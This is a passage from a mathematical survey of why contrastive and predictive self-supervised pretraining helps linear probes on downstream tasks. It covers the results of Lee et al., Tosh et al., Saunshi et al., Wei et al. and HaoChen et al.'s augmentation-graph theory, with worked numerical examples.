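The model also takes for granted that downstream classes look exactly as they did in pretraining. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, let them move. Suppose class $c$ has mean embedding $\mu_c$ in pretraining and $\mu'_c$ downstream, and write $\delta_c=\mu_c-\mu'_c$. The Jensen step still gives a loss in terms of the old means. A convex function lies above its tangents, so $\ell(v+\Delta)\ge\ell(v)+\ell'(v)\Delta$, and this converts the old means into the new ones:

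$$L^{\mu'}_{\text{sup}}(f)\;\le\;\frac{L_{\text{un}}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}-B(f),$$

$$B(f)=\mathbb E\left[\ell'\left(f(x)^\top(\mu'_{c^+}-\mu'_{c^-})\right)\,f(x)^\top(\delta_{c^+}-\delta_{c^-})\right],$$

where the average is over pairs of different classes. If no mean moves by more than $\epsilon$ and no embedding is longer than $R$, then under the hinge loss $B(f)$ is at most $2R\epsilon$ in size. In the example with 100 classes and a bound of 0.192, embeddings of length one and a shift of 0.05 would raise the bound to at most 0.292.

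In the proof, the means that serve as classifier weights shift, but the inputs $x$ still come from the pretraining distributions. A full account of a changed test set would need another term for the change in the inputs.

Alvandi and Rezaei propose measuring how far the mean embedding of a class absent from pretraining lies from the convex hull of the pretraining means, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A small distance does not guarantee good classification, because two new classes can have the same mean inside the hull, and then no mean classifier can tell them apart.

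## Predicting one part of the data from another

Many pretraining tasks use no negative samples and instead split each input into two parts, or views, and train a network to predict one from the other. The network might predict a photograph's colours from its greyscale version, a missing patch from the rest of the picture, or the next word from the words so far. Theories of why this helps assume that the two views share a hidden cause, such as the class of the object, and that a network must infer that cause to predict well. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) interprets image augmentation in the same way, with the content that an augmentation preserves as the common factor and whatever it changes as private to one view.

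### A small example with exact independence

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, study an encoder $f$ that predicts the second view $x_2$ from the first view $x_1$ by minimising the squared error $\mathbb E\|x_2-f(x_1)\|^2$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best encoder is the conditional average $f^*(x_1)=\mathbb E[x_2\mid x_1]$. They first assume that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent given the label $y$. They illustrate this with landscape photographs labelled desert, forest or sea, where the greyscale picture adds little information about the background colour once you know the label.

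To see what follows, suppose the background is always yellow, green or blue, coded as $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Deserts are yellow with probability 0.8 and have each other colour with probability 0.1. Forests are green and seas are blue with the same probabilities. Now take a greyscale picture that is a desert with probability 0.7, a forest with probability 0.2 and a sea with probability 0.1. The best prediction of its colour is

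$$0.7\,(0.8,0.1,0.1)+0.2\,(0.1,0.8,0.1)+0.1\,(0.1,0.1,0.8)=(0.59,\,0.24,\,0.17).$$

Subtracting 0.1 from each coordinate and dividing by 0.7 gives the class probabilities $(0.7,0.2,0.1)$. The same calculation works for every picture, however complicated the relation between grey pixels and classes. A linear probe can therefore compute the class probabilities from an embedding that the encoder learned without labels.

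In general,

$$f^*(x_1)=\sum_y P(y\mid x_1)\,\mathbb E[x_2\mid y]=A^\top p(x_1),$$

where $p(x_1)$ lists the class probabilities and row $y$ of the matrix $A$ is the average second view in class $y$. The proof uses independence once, to replace $\mathbb E[x_2\mid x_1,y]$ by $\mathbb E[x_2\mid y]$. If the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, some linear map undoes $A$. If forests and meadows had the same average colours, their rows would be equal and the embedding would reveal only the sum of their two probabilities.

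Lee and colleagues also bound the number of labels needed, and their bound does not depend on the size of the network. With $C$ classes and $n$ labelled examples, linear regression on $f^*(x_1)$ has an excess squared error of order $\sigma^2C/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels.

### When independence is only approximate

Exact independence given the label is, as Lee and colleagues put it, "rarely satisfied in practice". Their main theorem relaxes it in two ways. It allows an additional hidden variable $z$, because the label "building" alone is not enough to fill in a missing façade, while the architectural style and the positions of the windows help a great deal. It also allows some dependence to remain, which they measure by

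$$\varepsilon_{\text{CI}}^2=\mathbb E\left\|\,\mathbb E[x_2\mid x_1]-\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[x_2\mid y,z]\,\big|\,x_1\big]\right\|^2.$$

This is the average squared gap between the best prediction from $x_1$ and the best prediction that goes only through $y$ and $z$. If $x_2$ has $d$ dimensions, the excess squared error is at most of order

$$\sigma^2\frac dn+\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{CI}}^2+\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}^2}{\beta^2},$$

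again up to logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}^2$ is the average squared distance between the trained encoder and the ideal one, and $1/\beta$ is the most by which the linear map from embedding to label can stretch an error.

In the landscape example, $\beta$ is 0.7. Suppose a low sun in the greyscale picture moves the colour prediction to $(0.66,0.17,0.17)$ while the class probabilities stay the same. The linear rule then returns $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$, so a shift of 0.07 produces an error of 0.1. If the typical colour of each class had probability 0.4 and the other two had 0.3 each, $\beta$ would be 0.1, and the same shift would produce an error of 0.7. The theorem is therefore much more sensitive to leftover dependence when the second view is only weakly related to the label.

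The hidden variable $z$ cannot be arbitrarily detailed, because the theorem requires $x_2$ to have at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of $y$ and $z$ values. Without this requirement, setting $z=(x_1,x_2)$ would make any two views independent given $z$.

In simulations with Gaussian data, Lee and colleagues mixed a growing share of $x_1$ into $x_2$ and found that the error rose linearly with their measure of dependence. For a more realistic task, they used yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013 and trained a network to fill in the central square, which contains the face, from the surrounding rim. A linear model on the network's output predicted the year of the photograph better than models trained directly on the pixels, including ResNet-18, a standard image network.

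A linear encoder predicted the sitter's gender less accurately than the year, with both labels scaled to the same variance. The measured dependence left between rim and face was 9.32 given gender and 8.15 given year. These results agree with the theorem, but they compare only two labels.

### Topics from the two halves of a document

Independence is easier to defend for text if word order does not matter. In a topic model, each document has a vector $w$ of topic proportions, such as 70% sport and 30% business. The model generates each word by picking a topic according to $w$ and then a word from that topic's distribution. Given $w$, the first half of the document is independent of the second.

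Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, train a classifier to distinguish real documents from fakes that join the first half of one document to the second half of another. From the ideal classifier one can compute

$$g(x,x')=\frac{P(x,x')}{P(x)P(x')},$$

the same ratio that an ideal InfoNCE encoder learns. They then fix $M$ "landmark" documents $l_1,\dots,l_M$ and use $(g(x,l_1),\dots,g(x,l_M))$ as the embedding of $x$.

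If every document has a single topic $k$, independence gives

$$g(x,l)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,\frac{P(l\mid k)}{P(l)}.$$

This has the same form as the colour prediction. Suppose there are two equally common topics, sport and business. The first landmark is 1.8 times as likely under sport as it is overall, and 0.2 times as likely under business. The second landmark has the opposite pattern. A document that is about sport with probability 0.75 has the embedding $(1.4,\,0.6)$. Subtracting 0.2 from each coordinate and dividing by 1.6 gives the topic probabilities, $(0.75,\,0.25)$.

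For documents that mix topics, the theorem concerns averages over the posterior distribution of the topic proportions $w$ given the first half of the document, $x$. Tosh and colleagues assume that every topic has an anchor word, which occurs in no other topic, and that documents mixing all the topics have positive probability. Then for any polynomial $\Pi$ of degree $q$ in the topic proportions, some linear function of the embedding equals $\mathbb E[\Pi(w)\mid x]$. The construction uses $\binom{K+q}{q}$ landmarks for $K$ topics. With 20 topics, that is 231 landmarks for degree two and 10,626 for degree four. Because polynomials can approximate any continuous function of the topic proportions, linear rules on a long enough embedding can approximate the posterior mean of any such function.

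With an imperfect classifier and randomly chosen landmarks, the squared error is at most

$$\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\sigma_{\min}^2(1-f_{\max})^4}\left(2\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(3/\delta)}{M}}\right)$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\theta$ contains the coefficients of the target function and $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's squared distance from the ideal one. The constant $\sigma_{\min}$ shrinks as the landmarks become worse at telling topics apart. The largest probability that the classifier assigns to "same document" is $f_{\max}$, and at 0.9 it alone contributes a factor of 10,000. Tosh and colleagues think that this dependence is probably looser than necessary.

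On simulated documents of about 30 words covering 20 topics, the method recovered the right topic with high accuracy when the topics were distinct. Accuracy fell as the topics became more alike, and larger networks or more training documents recovered some of the lost accuracy. A second experiment used AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, with 116,000 unlabelled articles for pretraining and at most 4,000 labelled ones for fitting a linear classifier. The classifier did slightly better than one using averaged word vectors, and much better than one using word counts when labels were scarce. A topic model fitted directly to the articles did poorly. The articles may not follow a topic model closely, so the classifier's good result is weak evidence for the topic-model explanation. The experiment also used a learned encoder directly, without landmarks, which the theorem covers only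 through an approximation.

### Views that each suffice to predict the label

*Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu, 2021) replaces the assumption that the views are independent given the label with redundancy, which means that each view alone predicts the label almost as well as both together. Neither condition implies the other. If two views each match a binary label 80% of the time and err independently, they are independent given the label but far from redundant, because when they agree they are right 94% of the time. Two crops of a photograph that both clearly show a dog are redundant but still strongly dependent given the label.

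For a numerical label $y$, define

$$\varepsilon_i=\mathbb E\left[\left(\mathbb E[y\mid x_i]-\mathbb E[y\mid x_1,x_2]\right)^2\right],\qquad i=1,2.$$

Consider the roundabout prediction $\mu(x_1)=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[y\mid x_2]\,\big|\,x_1\big]$, which infers the second view from the first and then predicts $y$ from the inferred view alone. Tosh and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\mu(x_1)-\mathbb E[y\mid x_1,x_2]\right)^2\right]\le\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}\right)^2.$$

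This follows from comparing $\mu(x_1)$ with $\mathbb E[y\mid x_1]$. They differ by the average of $\mathbb E[y\mid x_2]-\mathbb E[y\mid x_1,x_2]$ over $x_2$. Averaging cannot raise the root-mean-square size of this difference above $\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}$. The gap between $\mathbb E[y\mid x_1]$ and the prediction from both views has root-mean-square size $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}$ by definition. If $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are both 0.01, the bound is 0.04, and doubling both values doubles the bound.

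The link to contrastive learning is that, for $x_2$ drawn independently of $x_1$,

$$\mu(x_1)=\mathbb E_{x_2}\left[\mathbb E[y\mid x_2]\,g(x_1,x_2)\right].$$

Replacing this average with an average over $m$ landmark views gives a weighted sum of the values $g(x_1,l_j)$, which is a linear function of the landmark embedding. The squared error from using finitely many landmarks falls as $1/m$. Since $g$ does not involve $y$, the same embedding works for every label for which the views are redundant. Kakade and Foster proved a similar result in 2007 for canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear functions of two views that correlate as strongly as possible, but they compared it only with the best linear predictor, whereas the comparison here is with the best predictor of any kind.

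Tosh and colleagues also treat encoders that learn $g(x_1,x_2)$ as an inner product of two embeddings, which is closer to practice. If the views are independent given a hidden variable with $S$ possible values, $S$-dimensional embeddings are enough. If pretraining does not reach the minimum loss, the added squared error is at most $\mathbb E[y^2]\,(1+g_{\max})^4$ times the excess pretraining loss, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest value of $g$.

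### Classification as sentence completion

In a language model, the two views are a piece of text and the word that follows it. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) observe in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* that many classification tasks amount to completing a sentence. For example, one can classify a film review by appending "This movie is" and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word. This is a linear classifier on the vector $p^*(s)$ of true next-word probabilities after the text $s$, with positive weights on words such as "good" and negative weights on words such as "boring".

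They call a task $(\tau,B)$-natural if such a classifier has loss at most $\tau$ with no weight larger than $B$ in size. This definition ties the text to the labels, and it assumes outright that a linear rule works on the true probabilities. The theorem then transfers the rule to a model whose cross-entropy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

$$L_{\text{task}}\le\tau+B\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

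The constant $\gamma$ accounts for the difference between the training text and the task. If typical film reviews make up a thousandth of the training text, $\gamma=0.001$. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that a small gap in cross-entropy means a small gap in probabilities.

The guarantee requires a very small $\varepsilon$. A hinge loss of zero requires $B\ge1$, and even with $B=1$ and $\gamma=0.001$, $\varepsilon$ must be as small as 0.000005 for the second term to be 0.1. This assumes the worst case, in which the model makes all its errors on film reviews. Saunshi and colleagues also give a refined bound that accounts for how the errors are spread. Under that bound, $\varepsilon=0.005$ is enough if the errors look like random noise unrelated to the text.

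The theorem is about probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but in practice people use the model's much shorter embedding $f(s)$. Saunshi and colleagues prove a second version for models that compute the probabilities from $f(s)$ and a vector for each word. This version is about the average of the word vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and it covers tasks that a linear rule can solve using only the directions that the word vectors span. They tested these features in 2020 with a small GPT-2 model. The percentages below are accuracies of linear classifiers, except in the last row.

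| Features | Film reviews | Film reviews with prompt | News topics | News topics with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding $f(s)$ | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Average word vector | 83.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Probabilities of at most 30 chosen words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Random projection of all probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

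Thirty well-chosen words give most of the accuracy, which supports the sentence-completion idea. But the theorem is about the average word vector, which the ordinary embedding $f(s)$ beats by 2 to 6 points. The two would be linearly related if the logarithm of the normalising constant in the probabilities were a quadratic function of the embedding. In GPT-2, the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the squared size of the average word vector unexplained, depending on the dataset. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why $f(s)$ works better.

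*The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that bounds based on cross-entropy can become vacuous for long sequences. To connect pretraining with later tasks, it instead proposes coverage, which is roughly whether the model gives enough probability to good responses. It proves that next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, but this result concerns further training of the model, not a linear probe. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) notes that earlier theories each explain one link between token prediction and later tasks, but don't jointly describe what information the model learns, how its embeddings encode it and which tasks benefit.

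### Masked words and hidden states

Saunshi and colleagues assume the class is linear in the word probabilities. *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2021) derives this from a model of how text is generated. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random from one position to the next, and each word depends only on the current state. The pretrained model predicts a masked word from all the others, and Wei and colleagues assume it does so perfectly. The downstream label is the output of a linear classifier applied to the probabilities of the initial hidden state given the text.

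Since the masked word is independent of the other words given its hidden state,

$$P(\text{word}\mid\text{other words})=W\,P(\text{state}\mid\text{other words}),$$

where column $h$ of $W$ lists the word probabilities in state $h$. If the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, a linear map recovers the state probabilities, and a linear classifier on the model's output computes the label exactly. The argument is that of Lee and colleagues, with word probabilities in place of average colours.

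Linear independence requires at least as many words as hidden states, but Wei and colleagues expect realistic models of language to have more hidden states than words. They weaken the requirement by using prompt tuning, which adds trainable vectors to the start of the input and leaves the pretrained model unchanged. In their theorem, a suitable prompt has the same effect as an extra observed word that rules out irrelevant states. Then only the columns of $W$ for the states that matter to the task need to be linearly independent, although the theorem also assumes a condition on which states can follow which.

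The model can also include a persistent memory, which might hold, for example, the location in a story. A noun such as "pasture" can reveal that location, while the word "the" gives almost no information about it. A classifier with an attention mechanism can pick out the informative positions, so the theorem requires independent columns only for those positions.

Wei and colleagues trained small masked language models on artificial text with a ten-word vocabulary and between 4 and 30 hidden states. Prompt tuning beat a linear classifier alone for every number of hidden states, especially above ten. When the data included a memory, the attention classifier came close to 100% accuracy. These experiments support the role of the theorems' conditions in artificial data, where the true states are known, but do not show how well natural text satisfies them. The theorems also have no error term for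 an imperfect language model, although the trained models were imperfect.

### Two crops of one photograph

The main objection to all the independence assumptions, as with the latent-class model, is that two crops of one photograph remain strongly dependent given the label.

In the extreme case, every crop is enough to identify its photograph. The best prediction of one crop from another is then the average crop of that photograph, whereas a prediction that uses only the label is the average crop of the whole class. In the theorem of Lee and colleagues, $\varepsilon_{\text{CI}}^2$ is then the average squared distance between these two predictions, so it includes every consistent difference between one dog photograph and another.

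One reply, as with latent classes, is to make the hidden cause $z$ finer than the label. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) starts from a latent instance, such as a particular object or scene, and draws two views independently from a sample of it. This describes augmentation much more believably. But if each photograph has its own value of $z$, Lee and colleagues' theorem requires at least one dimension per photograph, and its bound on the number of labels needed also grows with the number of photographs. To be useful, $z$ has to explain most of the dependence between crops while still taking values that recur across photographs.

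Another reply is that the two crops may be redundant, since each may clearly show that the picture contains a dog. The difficulty is then that $g$ can be very large. With 50,000 equally likely photographs that have no crops in common, $g$ is 50,000 for two crops of the same photograph and zero for all other pairs, so the factor $(1+g_{\max})^4$ is about $6\times10^{18}$. Landmarks do not help much either, because a crop has nonzero similarity only to landmarks from its own photograph.

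Lee and colleagues offer a third reply, based on a nonlinear form of canonical correlation analysis. It trains one encoder for each view so that their outputs agree, while keeping the output coordinates uncorrelated and of unit variance. This is close to SimSiam, a method for images that uses no negative samples. If the best classifier on either view alone errs at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, they bound the excess squared error by a quantity of order

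$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\lambda}+\sigma^2\frac Cn.$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the $C$-th maximal correlation between the views. It is close to 1 when at least $C$ uncorrelated features of one view can be predicted almost perfectly from the other. The bound does not involve conditional independence, but it is vacuous when every crop identifies its photograph and there are more photographs than classes, because then $\lambda=1$.

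Other work drops the independence assumption from part of the argument. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes finite-sample bounds on the pretraining loss that do not require the two members of an augmented pair to be independent, but using that loss to bound a linear classifier's error introduces further terms. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* assumes only that the two members of a positive pair nearly always have the same label. The bound it proves under this weaker assumption includes the variance of embeddings within a class, which the assumption does not limit. For example, the embeddings of crops of one dog can lie close together while those of different dogs lie far apart, a problem that the augmentation graph addresses.

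### The rules these theorems cover

Every rule in these theorems is linear with freely chosen weights, except the attention classifier of Wei and colleagues. The weights matter because they undo a matrix such as $A$ or $W$. The theorems do not cover nearest-centroid classification, k-NN or k-means, which have no such weights.

| Source | Condition on the data | Rule covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Views nearly independent given the label and a hidden variable | Linear regression on the embedding, with an extension to logistic loss |
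| Tosh and colleagues | Topic model with anchor words | Linear function of the landmark embedding |
| Tosh and colleagues | Each view nearly sufficient to predict the label | Linear function of the landmark embedding or of a learned embedding |
| Saunshi and colleagues | Class linear in the true next-word probabilities | Linear classifier on predicted probabilities or on the average word vector |
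| Wei and colleagues | Hidden Markov model with linearly independent word distributions | Linear classifier on predicted probabilities, with a tuned prompt or attention under weaker conditions |

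## The augmentation graph and spectral contrastive learning

Two crops of one photograph remain strongly dependent even when the class is known, which is a problem for both the latent-class and the two-view theories. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) replace the independence assumption with the assumption that augmentations of same-class photographs overlap. Two photographs of French bulldogs can be too different to share an augmentation, but a chain of other bulldog photographs can link them, with each photograph sharing an augmentation with the next. If such links are common within classes and rare between them, a linear classifier can recover the classes from the output of an encoder trained on augmented pairs.

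### The graph and its matrix

The augmentation graph has a node for every augmented input that could occur, including those that never appear in the training set. Write $\mathcal A(x\mid\bar x)$ for the probability that augmenting the original input $\bar x$ produces $x$. The weight of the edge between two nodes is

$$w_{xx'}=\mathbb E_{\bar x}\left[\mathcal A(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal A(x'\mid\bar x)\right],$$

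which is the probability that a positive pair consists of $x$ and $x'$ in that order. The weights add up to 1. A node's total weight, $w_x=\sum_{x'}w_{xx'}$, is the probability that a single random augmentation gives $x$.

Suppose, for example, that the only possible crops show the head, trunk or tail of a dog ($a$, $b$, $c$) or of a cat ($d$, $e$, $f$). Each photograph yields its possible crops with equal probability.

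| Photographs | Share of the total | Possible crops |
|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a dog's head | 8% | $a$ |
| Front half of a dog | 16% | $a$ or $b$ |
| Rear half of a dog | 16% | $b$ or $c$ |
| Close-up of a dog's tail | 8% | $c$ |
| The same four kinds for cats | 48% | $d$, $e$, $f$ in the same pattern |
| Animals that look like either species | 4%, split equally | $a$ or $d$; $b$ or $e$; $c$ or $f$ |

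A positive pair is $(a,b)$ with probability $0.16\times\frac12\times\frac12=0.04$. The pair $(a,c)$ never occurs, because no photograph yields both crops. All six crops are equally common, so $w_x=1/6$ for each.

HaoChen and colleagues divide each weight by $\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}$, which stops common crops from dominating, and call the result the normalised adjacency matrix $\bar A$. In the example, this multiplies every weight by 6:

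$$\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.74&0.24&0&0.02&0&0\\0.24&0.50&0.24&0&0.02&0\\0&0.24&0.74&0&0&0.02\\0.02&0&0&0.74&0.24&0\\0&0.02&0&0.24&0.50&0.24\\0&0&0.02&0&0.24&0.74\end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector of $\bar A$ is a list of values, one per crop. Multiplying it by $\bar A$ scales every value by the same factor, the eigenvalue.

| Eigenvalue | Values for $a,b,c,d,e,f$ | What the values distinguish |
|---|---|---|
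| 1 | $1,1,1,1,1,1$ | Nothing |
| 0.96 | $1,1,1,-1,-1,-1$ | Dogs from cats |
| 0.76 | $1,0,-1,1,0,-1$ | Heads from tails |
| 0.72 | $1,0,-1,-1,0,1$ | Heads from tails, with the sign reversed for cats |
| 0.28 | $1,-2,1,1,-2,1$ | Trunks from heads and tails |
| 0.24 | $1,-2,1,-1,2,-1$ | Trunks from heads and tails, with the sign reversed for cats |

A large eigenvalue means that its eigenvector usually takes similar values on the two members of a positive pair. The species differs in only 2% of pairs, so the eigenvector for species comes right after the constant one. Using these first two eigenvectors as coordinates places all dog crops at one point and all cat crops at another. Crops of the dog's head and tail coincide even though they never form a positive pair, because trunk crops link them.

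### From the matrix to a loss

For real images, $\bar A$ is far too large to store, let alone decompose. HaoChen and colleagues therefore look for a loss that a neural network can minimise and that leads to the same eigenvectors. They start from the best approximation of $\bar A$ by a matrix of low rank. Let $F$ have one row $u_x$ for each node and $k$ columns, and choose it to minimise

$$\left\|\bar A-FF^\top\right\|_F^2=\sum_{x,x'}\left(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}}-u_x^\top u_{x'}\right)^2.$$

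The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem implies that the best $F$ consists of the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_k$, each multiplied by $\sqrt{\gamma_i}$. Applying the same rotation or reflection to every row gives an equally good solution.

Next, substitute $u_x=\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$ and expand the square. The sum becomes

$$\sum_{x,x'}\frac{w_{xx'}^2}{w_xw_{x'}}\;-\;2\sum_{x,x'}w_{xx'}\,f(x)^\top f(x')\;+\;\sum_{x,x'}w_xw_{x'}\left(f(x)^\top f(x')\right)^2.$$

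The first sum does not involve $f$. Since $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of a positive pair, the second is an average over positive pairs. Since $w_xw_{x'}$ is the probability of drawing $x$ and $x'$ independently, the third is an average over negative samples. What remains is the spectral contrastive loss,

$$L(f)=-2\,\mathbb E\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right]+\mathbb E\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right].$$

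Random pairs are enough to estimate this loss without constructing the graph. In the example with $k=2$, the best encoder maps every dog crop to $(1,\,0.98)$ and every cat crop to $(1,\,-0.98)$, up to a rotation. Its loss is $-(1^2+0.96^2)\approx-1.92$, while an encoder that maps everything to $(1,0)$ has a loss of $-1$.

Like the spectral loss, InfoNCE rewards large inner products for positive pairs, but it penalises the negatives through the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The spectral loss uses an average of squared inner products instead, so even a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. It also needs no correction for class collisions, because its last term averages over all pairs by design, including those from the same class.

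### Assumptions and main theorem

The theorem needs a measure of how well a group of nodes holds together. The conductance of a group $S$ is the share of its weight that lies on edges leaving the group:

$$\phi(S)=\frac{W(S,S^c)}{W(S,S)+W(S,S^c)}.$$

Here $S^c$ is the set of nodes outside $S$, and $W(S,T)$ is the sum of the weights $w_{xx'}$ over all $x$ in $S$ and $x'$ in $T$.

We define $\rho_i$ by dividing all the nodes into $i$ non-empty groups so that the largest conductance among the groups is as small as possible. That conductance is $\rho_i$. In the example, separating dogs from cats gives $\rho_2=0.02$. Making three groups requires splitting at least one species, so $\rho_3$ is higher, at 0.24.

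HaoChen and colleagues assume the following about a task with $r$ classes:

- **At most $m$ clusters.** Every division of the graph into $m+1$ groups has a group with conductance at least $\rho$, so $\rho_{m+1}\ge\rho$.
- **Recoverable labels.** Some classifier can infer the label of the original input from one augmentation, with error at most $\alpha$.
- **An expressive encoder class.** The set $\mathcal F$ contains an encoder that minimises the spectral loss over all data.
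- **Enough dimensions.** The embedding dimension satisfies $k>2m$ and $k\ge2r$.

Their Theorem 3.8 then bounds the error of the best linear probe on the encoder $f^*$ that minimises the loss:

$$\text{error}(f^*)\;\le\;\tilde O\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}\right).$$

The notation $\tilde O$ leaves out a constant factor and a factor logarithmic in $k$. The probe classifies an original input by a majority vote over its augmentations.

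With $\alpha=10^{-6}$ and $\rho=0.01$, the ratio is $10^{-6}/10^{-4}=0.01$, which gives an error bound of about 1% before the omitted factors. Halving $\rho$ raises the bound to 4%, and at $\rho=0.001$ the ratio reaches 1 and the bound is useless. HaoChen and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be exponentially small for ordinary images, because augmentation hardly ever turns a husky and a Birman cat into the same picture. They expect $\rho$ to shrink much more slowly as the dimension of the data grows. In their experiments they measure accuracy but do not estimate $\alpha$ or $\rho$.

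The proof is short for two classes. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the classifier from the second assumption labels $x$ a dog, and 0 otherwise. If $g$ differs between two augmentations of one photograph, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them, so this happens in at most a fraction $2\alpha$ of positive pairs. Write $c_i$ for the component of $g$ along the $i$-th eigenvector, scaled so that the average of $g^2$ is $\sum_ic_i^2$. Then

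$$\mathbb E\left[\left(g(x)-g(x^+)\right)^2\right]=2\sum_i(1-\gamma_i)\,c_i^2\le2\alpha.$$

A linear function of the embedding can reproduce the first $k$ components exactly. The mean square of everything else is

$$\sum_{i>k}c_i^2\le\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma_{k+1}}.$$

An extension of Cheeger's inequality, which relates eigenvalues to conductance, shows that $1-\gamma_{k+1}$ is at least of order $\rho^2/\log k$. Thresholding the linear function at 1/2 to get a yes-or-no decision weakens the error bound by only a constant factor.

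The square of $\rho$ matters when a class is long and thin. Suppose each species had a chain of 30 crops from head to tail instead of three, with the same 4% of ambiguous photographs. The second-largest eigenvalue would then be 0.997, and its eigenvector would describe the position from head to tail. The eigenvector that separates the species would still have eigenvalue 0.96 but would come fifth, so the best embedding with four or fewer dimensions would lose the species entirely. Five dimensions would be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because $\alpha/\rho^2$ is above 15.

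HaoChen and colleagues relate their assumptions to the earlier ones using a walk that repeatedly replaces an augmented input with a positive partner. Arora and colleagues assume that one step removes all information about the starting input except its class. In the augmentation graph, this may take many steps, provided that the walk usually stays within the class during that time. After ten steps in the six-crop example, the position has a correlation of only 0.06 with the starting position, but the species is still the same with probability 0.83.

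### Classes made of several clusters

The clusters need not match the classes. Suppose the graph has three unconnected parts, for terriers, poodles and cats. Three eigenvectors then have eigenvalue 1, and with $k=3$ the ideal embedding maps the three clusters to perpendicular directions. In suitable coordinates, a linear rule with weights $(1,1,-1)$ separates dogs from cats, and one with weights $(1,-1,-1)$ separates terriers from the rest. Because each cluster has its own direction, a linear probe can group the clusters in any combination.

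The same pretrained encoder can therefore serve both a coarse task and a fine one. By contrast, HaoChen and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of pseudo-labelling, in which a model trains on its own predicted labels, essentially requires each class to be a single cluster.

However, the embedding dimension must exceed twice the number of clusters, even if the task has only two classes. The extra dimensions can also affect distances. With a third coordinate in the six-crop example, the dog's head is closer to the cat's head (1.96) than to the dog's own tail (2.14). A linear probe can give that coordinate zero weight, but a nearest-neighbour rule includes it in every distance.

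### From all possible data to a training set

The argument so far assumes that the encoder minimises the loss over all possible data. It does not carry over to a graph built from the training set, which has almost no edges between different images because two training images almost never share an exact augmentation. HaoChen and colleagues estimate that such a graph would need exponentially many images to be useful.

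They compare losses instead. The average spectral loss over $n$ training images is an unbiased estimate of the loss over all data. If the encoder class has low Rademacher complexity, the two losses are close for every encoder in it, so the encoder with the lowest training loss also has nearly the lowest loss overall. HaoChen and colleagues then show that a slightly higher pretraining loss leads to only slightly more classification error. With $n_{\text{lab}}$ labelled examples for the probe, their final bound has the form

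$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}\log k+\frac{ck}{\Delta^2}\left(\widehat{\mathcal R}(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\delta\right)+rC\sqrt{\frac{k}{n_{\text{lab}}}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n_{\text{lab}}}}$$

up to a constant, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term comes from the graph and remains even with unlimited data. In the second, $\widehat{\mathcal R}(\mathcal F)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which usually falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and $\Delta=\gamma_{\lfloor3k/4\rfloor}-\gamma_k$ is a gap between eigenvalues. The last two terms are the cost of fitting the probe, where $C$ limits the size of its weights. As in the bound of Arora and colleagues, only the unlabelled data pay for the complexity of the network.

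The number of unlabelled images needed is polynomial but can still be very large. HaoChen and colleagues give a bound of order $m^6R/(\epsilon^2\rho^4)$ for an added error of $\epsilon$, where $R$ measures the complexity of the network. With $m=10$ clusters, $\rho=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is $10^{16}R$. The bound does not include optimisation error.

### Gaussian clusters and curved surfaces

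HaoChen and colleagues prove that $\rho$ is large enough for some data when the augmentation adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. With this augmentation, two augmented points have an edge of appreciable weight between them only if they lie close together.

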